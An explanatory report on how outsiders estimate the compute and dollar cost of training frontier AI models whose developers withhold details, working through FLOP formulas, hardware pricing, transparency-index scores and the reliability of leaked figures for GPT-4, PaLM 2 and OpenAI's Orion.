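# Estimating the training costs of AI models whose developers do not disclose them

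## What must be known to price a training run, and what do developers withhold?

Training turns a large body of text, images or other data into a working AI model. A model such as GPT-4 or Claude consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that start out close to random. The developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For the largest models, the arithmetic behind these adjustments keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. The narrowest definition of training cost includes only the cost of those chips for that time. Wider definitions add the cost of earlier experiments, researchers' pay and data.

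Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware and energy cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Most leading developers publish neither what they spent nor the technical details needed to calculate it, so the available figures are mostly outsiders' estimates. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written for Our World in Data, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) charted the computing power used to train notable models since 1950, and most of their data points are indirect estimates from a single research group, Epoch AI. Ritchie and colleagues want better numbers to tell how much of AI's progress comes from more computing power, which is limited by chip factories and electricity supply, and how much comes from better methods, which could keep improving without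 more chips or electricity.

### Two ways to count the arithmetic

Analysts measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a run is its training compute. Analysts write these totals in scientific notation, where 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

An analyst who knows the model's design can count the operations directly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the page on which the group documents its methods, derives a rule for this. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. That is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

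training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

"Tokens" means tokens processed, so data used twice counts twice. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are only some of the total. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) states in its technical report that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3e24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure about 18 times as high.

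The factor of 6 is approximate. Epoch AI also counts the arithmetic layer by layer for the small translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. The total is 7.0e18 FLOP. Multiplying 6 by the model's 210 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens it processed gives 9.5e18, about a third too high. Most of the gap comes from the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which hold many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. Those tables are a small part of a very large model, and an error of this size matters much less than not knowing the number of parameters or tokens.

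The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The number of chips multiplied by the hours they run gives chip-hours. Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second, according to its manufacturer. Utilization is the share of that peak that a run achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI estimates it at around 30 to 50% for large runs.

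Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI stated in a blog post that one version, iGPT-L, had taken roughly 2,500 days of computing on a single V100, a chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent spread over many chips. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

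OpenAI supplied only the chip-days and the type of chip. Epoch AI had to assume the utilization and guess that the run used 16-bit numbers. The guess matters because chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the number format, Epoch AI estimates that the missing detail could change the result by a factor of four. It therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

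When a developer publishes enough for both methods, each can be used to check the other. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes a table of what open-model developers have disclosed. For Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, it lists 70 billion parameters, about 15 trillion tokens and about 6 million hours on Nvidia's H200 chip. Counting operations gives 6.3e24 FLOP. Six million hours at the H200's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second would have given 2.1e25 FLOP, so utilization was about 30%, which is at the bottom of the usual range but believable.

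### From FLOP to dollars

To estimate the cost of a training run, an analyst divides its total compute by the compute each chip delivers per hour, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989e12 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, it performs about 4e14 FLOP per second, or 1.4e18 per hour. A run of 1e26 FLOP would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips could deliver in two months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

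These inputs are illustrative. The same run costs $187 million at 30% utilization and $112 million at 50%. The hourly price can change the estimate even more, because it depends on whether the analyst assumes the developer rents or owns its chips.

Renting is the simpler case: find a cloud company's price for the chip and multiply by chip-hours. For ownership, Cottier and colleagues built a depreciation model. They start from the purchase price of a chip together with its share of the server and the network equipment. They then let that value fall by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the pace at which newer chips offer more performance for the money, so a chip bought one year before training starts has kept about 72% of its price. The run pays only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

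hardware cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the depreciation rate converted into a yearly fraction. A chip worth $30,000 at the start would cost about $1.10 an hour. Electricity adds a further cost, which is the product of the price per kilowatt-hour, the chip's rated power, the average share of that power the chip draws, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the number of chip-hours.

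For the same class of models, cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from the ownership method. Cottier and colleagues trust the ownership figures more for frontier developers, which mostly own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies at unadvertised prices. So the $140 million run might equally be priced at $70 million. If utilization also varies, the range is $56 million to $187 million, even though the example treats training compute as known exactly. The choice of method matters much less for trends, since estimated costs grew 2.5-fold a year with rental prices and 2.4-fold with the ownership method.

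Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy, on a cluster that cost about $800 million to acquire. The cluster still had most of its value when training ended. The acquisition cost is a better guide than the $40 million to who can afford to enter the business.

DeepSeek published nearly the whole cost calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which is rare for a large model. The training run used H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

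| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek measured the hours but says it assumed the $2 hourly price per chip. It describes the 2,048-chip cluster as its own, so the $5.576 million is best read as what renting equivalent hardware would have cost, not necessarily as an amount anyone paid.

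An outside estimate roughly matches the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the model's published design and estimated 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% below the reported total. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was about half of DeepSeek's figure, almost entirely because it implied a price of little more than $1 per chip-hour.

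That check also shows how an analyst might estimate a missing token count. In place of DeepSeek's figure, it used the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For 671 billion parameters the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. The match looks like luck, and the rule is a poor substitute for a disclosed number. For Apertus-70B it gives 1.4 trillion tokens, but the developers used about 15 trillion. Developers often train on far more tokens than the rule suggests because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterward.

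### The final run and everything around it

DeepSeek warned that its $5.576 million total leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The table also has no line for salaries or for training the R1-series model whose reasoning skills DeepSeek transferred into V3 during post-training. The figure is the cost of the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produced the released model. The development cost, which also includes experiments, failed attempts and staff, can be several times larger.

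It is hard for outsiders to estimate how much more compute a model's whole development takes than its final training run. Cottier and colleagues examined public information about the language models GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and about Meta's computing in general, and concluded that the whole development probably takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. For DeepSeek-V3, that would mean $7 million to $22 million of compute if the company experiments about as much as the developers of those older models did, which is an open question.

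To price the people, they worked from the list of contributors on each model's paper. OpenAI named 284 for GPT-4. The estimate assumes that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of full-time work on the model and cost about $330,000 a year in salary, equity and overheads. With pay added to hardware and energy, the development costs of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra divide as follows:

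| Component | Share of development cost, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47 to 64% |
| Research and development staff, including equity | 29 to 49% |
| Energy | 2 to 6% |

The staff share is the least certain of these. It drops to a third or less if equity is left out, and the 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 listed contributors and used Google's own chips, cheaper for Google than Nvidia's would be. Cottier and colleagues think that share is unusually high for a frontier model. Even so, an estimate that counts only chips could easily miss a third of the total cost. For GPT-4, hardware alone comes to $90 million over all of development, compared with $40 million for the hardware and energy of the final run. Depending on the definition, the same paper supports a "cost of GPT-4" of $40 million, well over $90 million with staff included, or $800 million.

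Two companies have published their own cost breakdowns, both quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of AI companies' openness. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, reported $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. The final run was about a fifth of IBM's total and, as Wan and colleagues read the figures, about four-fifths of Writer's. These models are small by frontier standards, so the ratios may not hold for larger ones. IBM's largest expense was data, and the Cottier model omits the cost of acquiring data, as well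 as the cost of the data center building.

What counts as the final run has become less clear as developers do more training after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, a negligible share of its total. MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model in the table in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, underwent three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. In this form of post-training, the model practices tasks and the developer rewards good answers. That stage took about 258,000 chip-hours and cost $0.53 million, which an estimate based only on pre-training tokens would leave out.

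### What developers withhold

In a 2020 blog post, OpenAI disclosed how many chip-days it took to train ImageGPT. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, withholds the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how the company built the dataset. The stated reasons are "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". The report does contain graphs of performance against training compute, with the horizontal axis rescaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can see that some of the smaller models used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not the absolute amount for any model.

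OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. But it did not publish any of the inputs to either compute formula. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of leaked details, and Epoch places it in its least certain grade.

The transparency index shows most clearly how common it has become for developers to withhold this information. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, nine of them about compute. Those nine cover the compute used for the final run, the total including research, the duration, the hardware, who provided the hardware, the energy used, the carbon emitted, the water used, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

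| Company | Compute questions satisfied, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

Developers most often disclosed the name of their compute provider, which helps little in estimating cost. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the training compute of the final run, and only they disclosed a cost. Wan and colleagues add that developers reveal the least about training compute for the models that Epoch AI believes used the most. Outside estimates are therefore weakest for the most expensive training runs.

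The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in that edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the team had also made several questions stricter, and the paper counts 55 of the 100 questions as entirely new, so some of the 17-point drop must come from harder marking. Two other changes are clearer evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6e23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

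Wan and colleagues suspect that companies that spend heavily on computing see it as a competitive advantage and want to hide it from rivals, which matches the first of OpenAI's two reasons. They also note that IBM answered every question in the category, and conclude that openness is largely a matter of choice. This is slightly overstated, since IBM and Writer are not competing to build the most advanced models and have less to give away. Still, the practical obstacles are small. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler observe that the companies already have the data and could publish it at any time.

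OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open model, though the table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* leaves its training tokens and cost blank. At $2 an hour, that much time would cost $4.2 million. At the usual utilization, it would provide 2.2e24 to 3.7e24 FLOP. This is puzzling, because a model with about 5 billion active parameters would have to process at least 70 trillion tokens to use that much compute, around five times DeepSeek-V3's count. Either the utilization was unusually low or much of the time went into post-training, where the simple formula fits badly, but we can't tell which from the published number.

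Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own metrics. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic put most of its 2026 Claude models at no more than 1e26 FLOP in December of that year. At the illustrative prices above, that limit corresponds to about $140 million per model. Because it is an upper limit for an unnamed group of models, it does not establish the cost of any particular one.

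For most frontier models, then, an estimator has to replace the missing inputs with indirect evidence:

| Withheld quantity | Evidence that can stand in for it |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | Leaked technical details; the price and speed at which the developer serves the model |
| Training tokens | Leaked technical details; token counts of comparable open models |
| Number of chips and training time | Leaked technical details; investor documents that describe computing contracts |
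| Utilization | The 30 to 50% typical of large runs |
| Training compute | Benchmark scores, set against models whose compute is known |
| Price per chip-hour | Public rental rates; purchase prices with depreciation |
| Cost of the final training run | Executives' remarks; estimated chip-hours times a price |
| Development cost | Company accounts and investor documents; the final run scaled up for experiments, plus staff |

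## How reliable are leaked technical details?

The best-known leak about a training run concerns GPT-4. On July 10, 2023, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research and consulting firm, published a paywalled article with figures for the model's size, data and hardware, which OpenAI had withheld. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that the information came "from many sources" but named none. Patel, the firm's chief analyst, repeated some of the details in an interview with the news site Semafor without explaining how SemiAnalysis got them.

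A GitHub user, ykk648 (2023), posted a copy of the full paid text the next day. It gives these figures:

| Quantity | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts (the blocks among which the model routes each token) | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each; 2 work on any one token |
| Parameters that every token uses | About 55 billion |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
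| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, counting text used twice and code used four times |
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100 |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | About 32 to 36% |
| Training compute | About 2.15e25 FLOP |
| Cost | About $63 million at $1 per chip-hour |

Patel and Wong's confidence varies from line to line. They "believe" their parameter total, "hear" that OpenAI split the model's layers across 15 groups of chips, and call the method for choosing experts "allegedly quite simple". They state the token count, chip count and training compute without qualification, but admit they found out little about the data OpenAI used to train the model from human feedback. One would expect such patchy knowledge from people piecing together several informants' accounts, but a reader can't tell which lines came from someone with direct knowledge.

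Of the numbers in the table, the $63 million is the least directly based on the leak, because it depends on a price of $1 per chip-hour that Patel and Wong introduce with an "if". *The AI Brick Wall*, which their firm SemiAnalysis had published six months earlier, in January 2023, estimated that training a trillion-parameter model without a mixture-of-experts design would cost about $300 million, using 100,000 A100s for about three months. That works out at roughly $1.40 per chip-hour, and at that price the GPT-4 run would have cost $75 million to $84 million. Patel and Wong also warn that the $63 million leaves out experiments, failed runs, data gathering, staff and training from human feedback.

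### From paywall to common knowledge

Many readers saw the leaked GPT-4 figures in a free summary that Yam Peleg posted on social media. According to *GPT-4 details are leaked*, from the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, Peleg took the summary down within hours because of copyright claims, and someone pasted the text elsewhere. Thompson (2023), who tracks language models on the site LifeArchitect.ai, also kept a copy. The removal is not evidence that the figures were right, because a copyright claim is about who owns the wording.

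One surviving copy, *GPT-4's details are leaked* on the forum feddit.it, shows how Peleg's version differs from the paid text. Peleg labeled the mixture-of-experts design "Confirmed", stated as fact the 15 groups of chips that Patel and Wong had only heard about, and omitted the warning about what the $63 million excludes. To show that 13 trillion tokens was plausible, Patel and Wong had mentioned that RefinedWeb, a dataset filtered from the Common Crawl archive of web pages, holds about 5 trillion. Peleg turned this into two datasets of 5 trillion tokens each, treated them as part of GPT-4's training data, and speculated that the unexplained remainder was a secret collection of college textbooks.

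The news site The Decoder then listed both datasets among GPT-4's training data and gave the $63 million figure without the warning, in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Its update is dated July 11, one day after the original article.

Accounts of the leaked details shared mistakes as well as figures. Patel and Wong wrote that GPT-4 needs about 560 trillion FLOP to generate one token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, the correct figure is 560 billion, a thousandth as much. A commenter questioned the unit within hours. Peleg's summary has the same error. A shared mistake like this is good evidence that one writer copied another.

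SemiAnalysis probably calculated both the 560 and the 3,700 that the article gives for a model without experts from the parameter counts. Apart from the unit, 560 is twice 280, and 3,700 is about twice 1,831. A precise figure in the article may therefore not have come from a source.

### Do the figures add up?

The active parameter count is easy to check. Two experts of 111 billion parameters plus the 55 billion that every token uses make 277 billion, which Patel and Wong round to 280 billion. All 16 experts plus the same 55 billion make 1.83 trillion, in line with the reported total. Counting operations then gives:

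6 × 277e9 × 13e12 = 2.16e25 FLOP

For the hardware method, the A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The calculation for each end of the reported duration is:

25,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 312e12 × 0.36 = 2.18e25 FLOP

25,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 312e12 × 0.32 = 2.16e25 FLOP

All three results are within 2% of the reported 2.15e25, but the two methods behind them almost certainly do not confirm each other, even though their inputs differ. Engineers normally measure a training run's utilization by dividing the operations the model's design requires by the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. If SemiAnalysis or one of its sources obtained the 32 to 36% that way, multiplying it by the chips' capacity returns the operation count used to calculate it. The agreement would then be just as close if the parameters, the tokens or the chip count were badly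 wrong.

The ranges support the same conclusion. The article gives a range for both duration and utilization but a single number for training compute, which is consistent only if the longer duration goes with the lower utilization. The opposite pairings give 1.9e25 and 2.4e25 FLOP. Dividing 2.18e25 FLOP, the compute implied by the rounded 280 billion active parameters, by the cluster's peak capacity gives a utilization of 36.0% for 90 days and 32.4% for 100 days, which matches the article's range to the nearest percent.

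We can still apply a weaker test by checking whether the leaked figures imply a utilization within the usual 30 to 50%. To perform 2.15e25 FLOP in 95 days at that utilization, OpenAI would have needed roughly 17,000 to 28,000 A100s. 5,000 chips could not have finished in time even at full utilization, and 100,000 would have implied an implausibly low utilization. The reported 25,000 passes, but 18,000 would too, so the test can't confirm the exact number.

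Some engineering details pass similar checks. Spreading 1.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, over 15 groups of eight chips takes 30 gigabytes per chip. This matches the article's figure and fits in the smaller, 40-gigabyte version of the A100. Again, someone who knew the parameter count and the grouping could have calculated the memory figure from them.

The reported cost of $63 million matches less closely. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 million to 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $54 million to $60 million at $1 per chip-hour. To reach $63 million, the run would have had to last 105 days, or the price would have had to be between $1.05 and $1.17. The gap is at most 17%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the price. But it suggests that somebody calculated the cost from slightly different inputs than those printed with it, or rounded carelessly.

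Patel and Wong add that a developer could repeat GPT-4's training in mid-2023 on about 8,192 H100s in 55 days for $21.5 million. That cost is consistent with their price of $2 per chip-hour, but the speed is optimistic. It requires 56% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, or 28% in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed. These figures are SemiAnalysis's projection for a hypothetical run, so no insider could have leaked them as facts about GPT-4.

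Patel and Wong also write that after the text-only stage, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 2 trillion more tokens to handle images. The 2.15e25 FLOP figure must exclude this training, because 13 trillion tokens already account for the whole figure. At 277 billion active parameters, the image training would add about 3.3e24 FLOP, or 15%, and somewhat more once the separate image-processing part of the model is included.

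### The 2024 revision

In June 2024, SemiAnalysis published *100,000 H100 Clusters*, in which Patel and Nishball (2024) used GPT-4 as a yardstick for newer data centers. They gave the same training compute and duration as SemiAnalysis had earlier, but only about 20,000 A100s. They put the cluster's peak speed at 6.28e18 FLOP per second, which is what 20,000 of these chips should deliver. The passage doesn't include a reason for the lower chip count.

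| | July 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | About 25,000 | About 20,000 |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days | 90 to 100 days |
| Training compute | 2.15e25 FLOP | 2.15e25 FLOP |
| Utilization | 32 to 36%, as reported | 40 to 44%, implied |
| Chip-hours | 54 to 60 million | 43 to 48 million |
| Cost at $1 per chip-hour | $54 to $60 million ($63 million as reported) | $43 to $48 million |

Because a fifth fewer chips did the same work in the same time, utilization must have been higher, at about 42% in the middle of the range. This undercuts part of the 2023 article, in which Patel and Wong called 32 to 36% "extremely low" and attributed it to slow connections between parts of the cluster and constant hardware failures, which forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. Those problems may well have been real, but they are no longer needed to explain the utilization, since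 42% is ordinary for a large run.

The revision reduced the cluster size but left the training compute at 2.15e25 FLOP, which suggests that SemiAnalysis didn't calculate the compute from the hardware. The firm more likely calculated it from the parameter and token counts, or got the total directly from a source. The compute is therefore a steadier basis for estimating GPT-4's cost than the chip-hours, which fell by 20% between two of the firm's articles.

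### Has anyone confirmed the GPT-4 figures?

*The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article published almost two years after GPT-4's release, reported that OpenAI had never disclosed the model's exact size or how much data it used.

Others had described GPT-4 before SemiAnalysis did. In March 2023 Semafor reported that it had 1 trillion parameters, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. In June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said it had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people pass such information around but don't want to say it aloud. The Decoder presented the SemiAnalysis article as confirming what Hotz and others had said.

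Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on GPT-4's total parameter count but disagree on the number and size of its experts. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate of training compute, which depends on the active parameters. If GPT-4 used two of Hotz's eight experts for each token, it would have at least 440 billion active parameters, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4e25 FLOP, about 60% more than SemiAnalysis reported. Chintala's remark also raises the possibility that all three were repeating one industry rumor, in which case they may amount to a single source.

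Nvidia seems a more reliable source, since it made the chips. In his keynote at the company's developer conference in March 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang said the latest OpenAI model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the study notes *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He added that training a GPT model of that size "apparently" took three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. Nvidia kept using the parameter figure. A chart of model sizes in a conference presentation by Tirumala and Wong (2024) lists "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts) alongside GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and Nvidia's developer blog uses the same name for a model on which the company compares the speed of its systems.

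Nvidia would be unlikely to build its comparisons around a model size it knew to be wrong. But people say "apparently" when they repeat something they have heard, and Huang's figure of 25,000 chips matches the one SemiAnalysis had published eight months earlier and would lower three months later. The duration he gave is less precise than the leak's and allows anything from about 55 million to 90 million chip-hours. We can't tell from his remarks whether Nvidia had its own knowledge of the cluster or was relying on the same article as everyone else.

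ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports that Huang also gave an amount of computation, "30 billion quadrillion floating point operations", or 3e25 FLOP, which is close to the leaked 2.15e25. The match may be a coincidence, because Huang described the calculation as model size multiplied by "several trillion" tokens. If model size means all 1.8 trillion parameters, the standard formula gives 2.8 trillion tokens for 3e25 FLOP, whereas the leaked figures are 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens.

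Later journalism repeats the leaked figures without adding evidence. Kahn attributes the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters to outside experts. A December 2024 Wall Street Journal article gives 13 trillion as an estimate of GPT-4's training tokens. Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate also relies on secondhand reports, so it is not independent evidence.

### PaLM 2: a leak with something official to check against

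In May 2023, a week after Google released its language model PaLM 2, the broadcaster CNBC reported that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. Computing, in *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, relayed the story, and The Memo's *PaLM 2 release* (2023), an issue of Thompson's newsletter, credits CNBC with a parameter count as well, 340 billion. The two numbers give:

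6 × 340e9 × 3.6e12 = 7.3e24 FLOP

The leaked details of PaLM 2 can be checked against statements Google had already made. Google describes PaLM 2 as smaller than its predecessor, PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Its technical report, as Synced (2023) summarized it, adds that the largest PaLM 2 model is significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but used more training compute. PaLM's 540 billion parameters and roughly 0.78 trillion training tokens imply 2.5e24 FLOP. Based on the leaked figures, PaLM 2 would be 37% smaller than PaLM and would have used nearly three times the compute, which is consistent with Google's statements.

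These tests are easy to pass, though. With 340 billion parameters, PaLM 2 would have used more training compute than PaLM at any token count above about 1.2 trillion. Patel and Wong mention that Google "allegedly" trained PaLM 2 on about 5 trillion tokens, almost 40% more than CNBC reported, which would raise the estimate to 1.0e25 FLOP. These two reports, less than two months apart, give some idea of how much leaks about the same model can differ even when neither is absurd.

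### Orion: a leaked cost

The Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI's Orion project, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), focused more on money than engineering. It described repeated training runs, each costing about half a billion dollars. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the report at length, including its attributions. The report said OpenAI had conducted at least two large runs, each lasting months, and cited "people close to the project" as saying the results fell short of what researchers had hoped for.

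Slashdot's post attributes the disappointing results to human sources, but it gives the half-billion cost in a bracketed paraphrase outside that passage, with no stated source. The figure could come from OpenAI's books, an insider's guess or a calculation by outsiders, and an estimator would treat these three possibilities very differently.

Later evidence supported other parts of the story. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4.5 was the model "we called Orion internally". His announcement supports the reporting on the project's existence and name, but not its cost. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5's final training run cost about $400 million, which is close to the Journal's figure for a single run. The Journal's report of at least two runs implies that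 OpenAI spent $1 billion or more on computing for the project, so half a billion is too low as a development cost.

Estimating training compute from this leak requires further assumptions. If OpenAI used H100s at 40% utilization, $500 million would buy about 3.6e26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and twice as much at $1.

### Judging a leak

The reliability of a leaked figure depends partly on how close the source was to the facts. This has to be judged separately for each number, since one article can mix an engineer's recollection with the reporter's arithmetic. An engineer might also know the exact number of layers but have no idea what the company paid for its chips. "People close to the project" is a vague attribution, but it is more informative than "many sources", and both are better than just "apparently".

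Independent reports of a figure are stronger evidence than any number of repetitions that trace back to one report. Identical rounding and shared mistakes suggest copying, as with Peleg's 560 trillion. Small disagreements can be reassuring, because people with separate information rarely give exactly the same figures. Hotz reported eight experts and SemiAnalysis reported 16, which may mean that they relied on two different informants with partial knowledge. If so, their reports would lend some support to the total parameter count they share, but very little to the number of active parameters.

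Specific figures in a leak are useful because later evidence can contradict them, but sounding authoritative is a poor reason to believe them. SemiAnalysis's figure of 25,000 chips could be revised to 20,000, whereas a claim that OpenAI used "tens of thousands" would have been much less useful because it fits both numbers. If a leak's numbers are inconsistent with each other, something in it is wrong. Consistency is weaker evidence that a leak is accurate, since someone who knew the formulas could have made the numbers fit.

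The sources' motives are harder to weigh. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions and advice, and it gains attention by knowing what others don't, which gives it a reason to fill gaps with calculations. It also argued in the same article that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret because rivals could replicate it, and a full list of specifications makes that argument more persuasive. However, its customers work in the chip and AI industries, and some could spot invented details. The people who talked about Orion were unlikely to be promoting OpenAI, since they described a setback at a time when investors had valued the company at $157 billion, largely on the promise of GPT-5. But people unhappy with a project may also exaggerate its cost.

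A developer's confirmation settles only the point it confirms. Altman's naming of Orion is evidence that the reporters had real access, so it should slightly raise confidence in the rest of their account. The leaked details about GPT-4 have no similar confirmation.

Even a correct leak can mislead if it describes a different quantity from the one being estimated. *Report on Frontier Model Training* cites leaks indicating that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, and uses them with other evidence to estimate the model's total cost at $500 million. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's $63 million because the larger figure includes the company's other work that year, while SemiAnalysis's covers a single training run.

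The most defensible way to use the GPT-4 leak is to take 2.2e25 FLOP as a rough estimate of the text-training compute, set aside the reported utilization, and vary both the chip count and the price. The final run then costs between $43 million (20,000 chips for 90 days at $1 per chip-hour) and $84 million (25,000 chips for 100 days at $1.40). Altman's figure for GPT-4, more than $100 million, is above that range.

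## What does an executive's remark about cost establish?

Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 13, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), a month after the model's release. Kundu, in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reports that someone asked Altman about speculation that training had cost $100 million, and that he said it had cost more but didn't elaborate. Kundu paraphrases both the question and the answer. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, quotes only the words "more than" and writes that Altman "vaguely pegged" the cost.

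The $100 million figure therefore came from the rumor, not from Altman. If the rumor had been $50 million, he could have given the same answer, and people would now be repeating a figure half as large. His answer sets only a lower bound, so it fits a true cost of $101 million as well as one of $800 million. If the model had cost eight times the rumored amount, he might have said "much more", but that is a guess about how he talks.

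Altman also didn't define "cost". Outside estimates for GPT-4 fall on both sides of $100 million, depending on what they count:

| What "cost" might mean | Outside estimate for GPT-4 | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value and energy used up in the final run | $40 million | No |
| Final run, from the leaked chip-hours at $1 to $1.40 each | $43 to $84 million | No |
| Hardware value used up over all of development | $90 million | Not quite |
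| All of development, with staff and energy | About $140 to $190 million | Yes |
| Buying the cluster | $800 million | Yes |

Cottier and colleagues found that hardware accounts for 47 to 64% of the cost, so dividing the $90 million of hardware by that share gives $140 to $190 million.

Altman's answer contradicts none of these estimates. He may have been including more than the final run, so his answer doesn't necessarily correct the leaked figures. If he meant only the final run, either OpenAI paid at least $1.67 to $2.31 for each of the 43 to 60 million chip-hours in the leak, or the leak understates the hours.

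The same ambiguity affects any estimate of training compute based on the remark. At $1 per A100-hour and 40% utilization, $100 million pays for 4.5e25 FLOP, about twice the leaked total. The two figures roughly agree if half the money went to experiments and salaries, but an analyst who assumed that all of it went into the final run might conclude that the leak was badly wrong.

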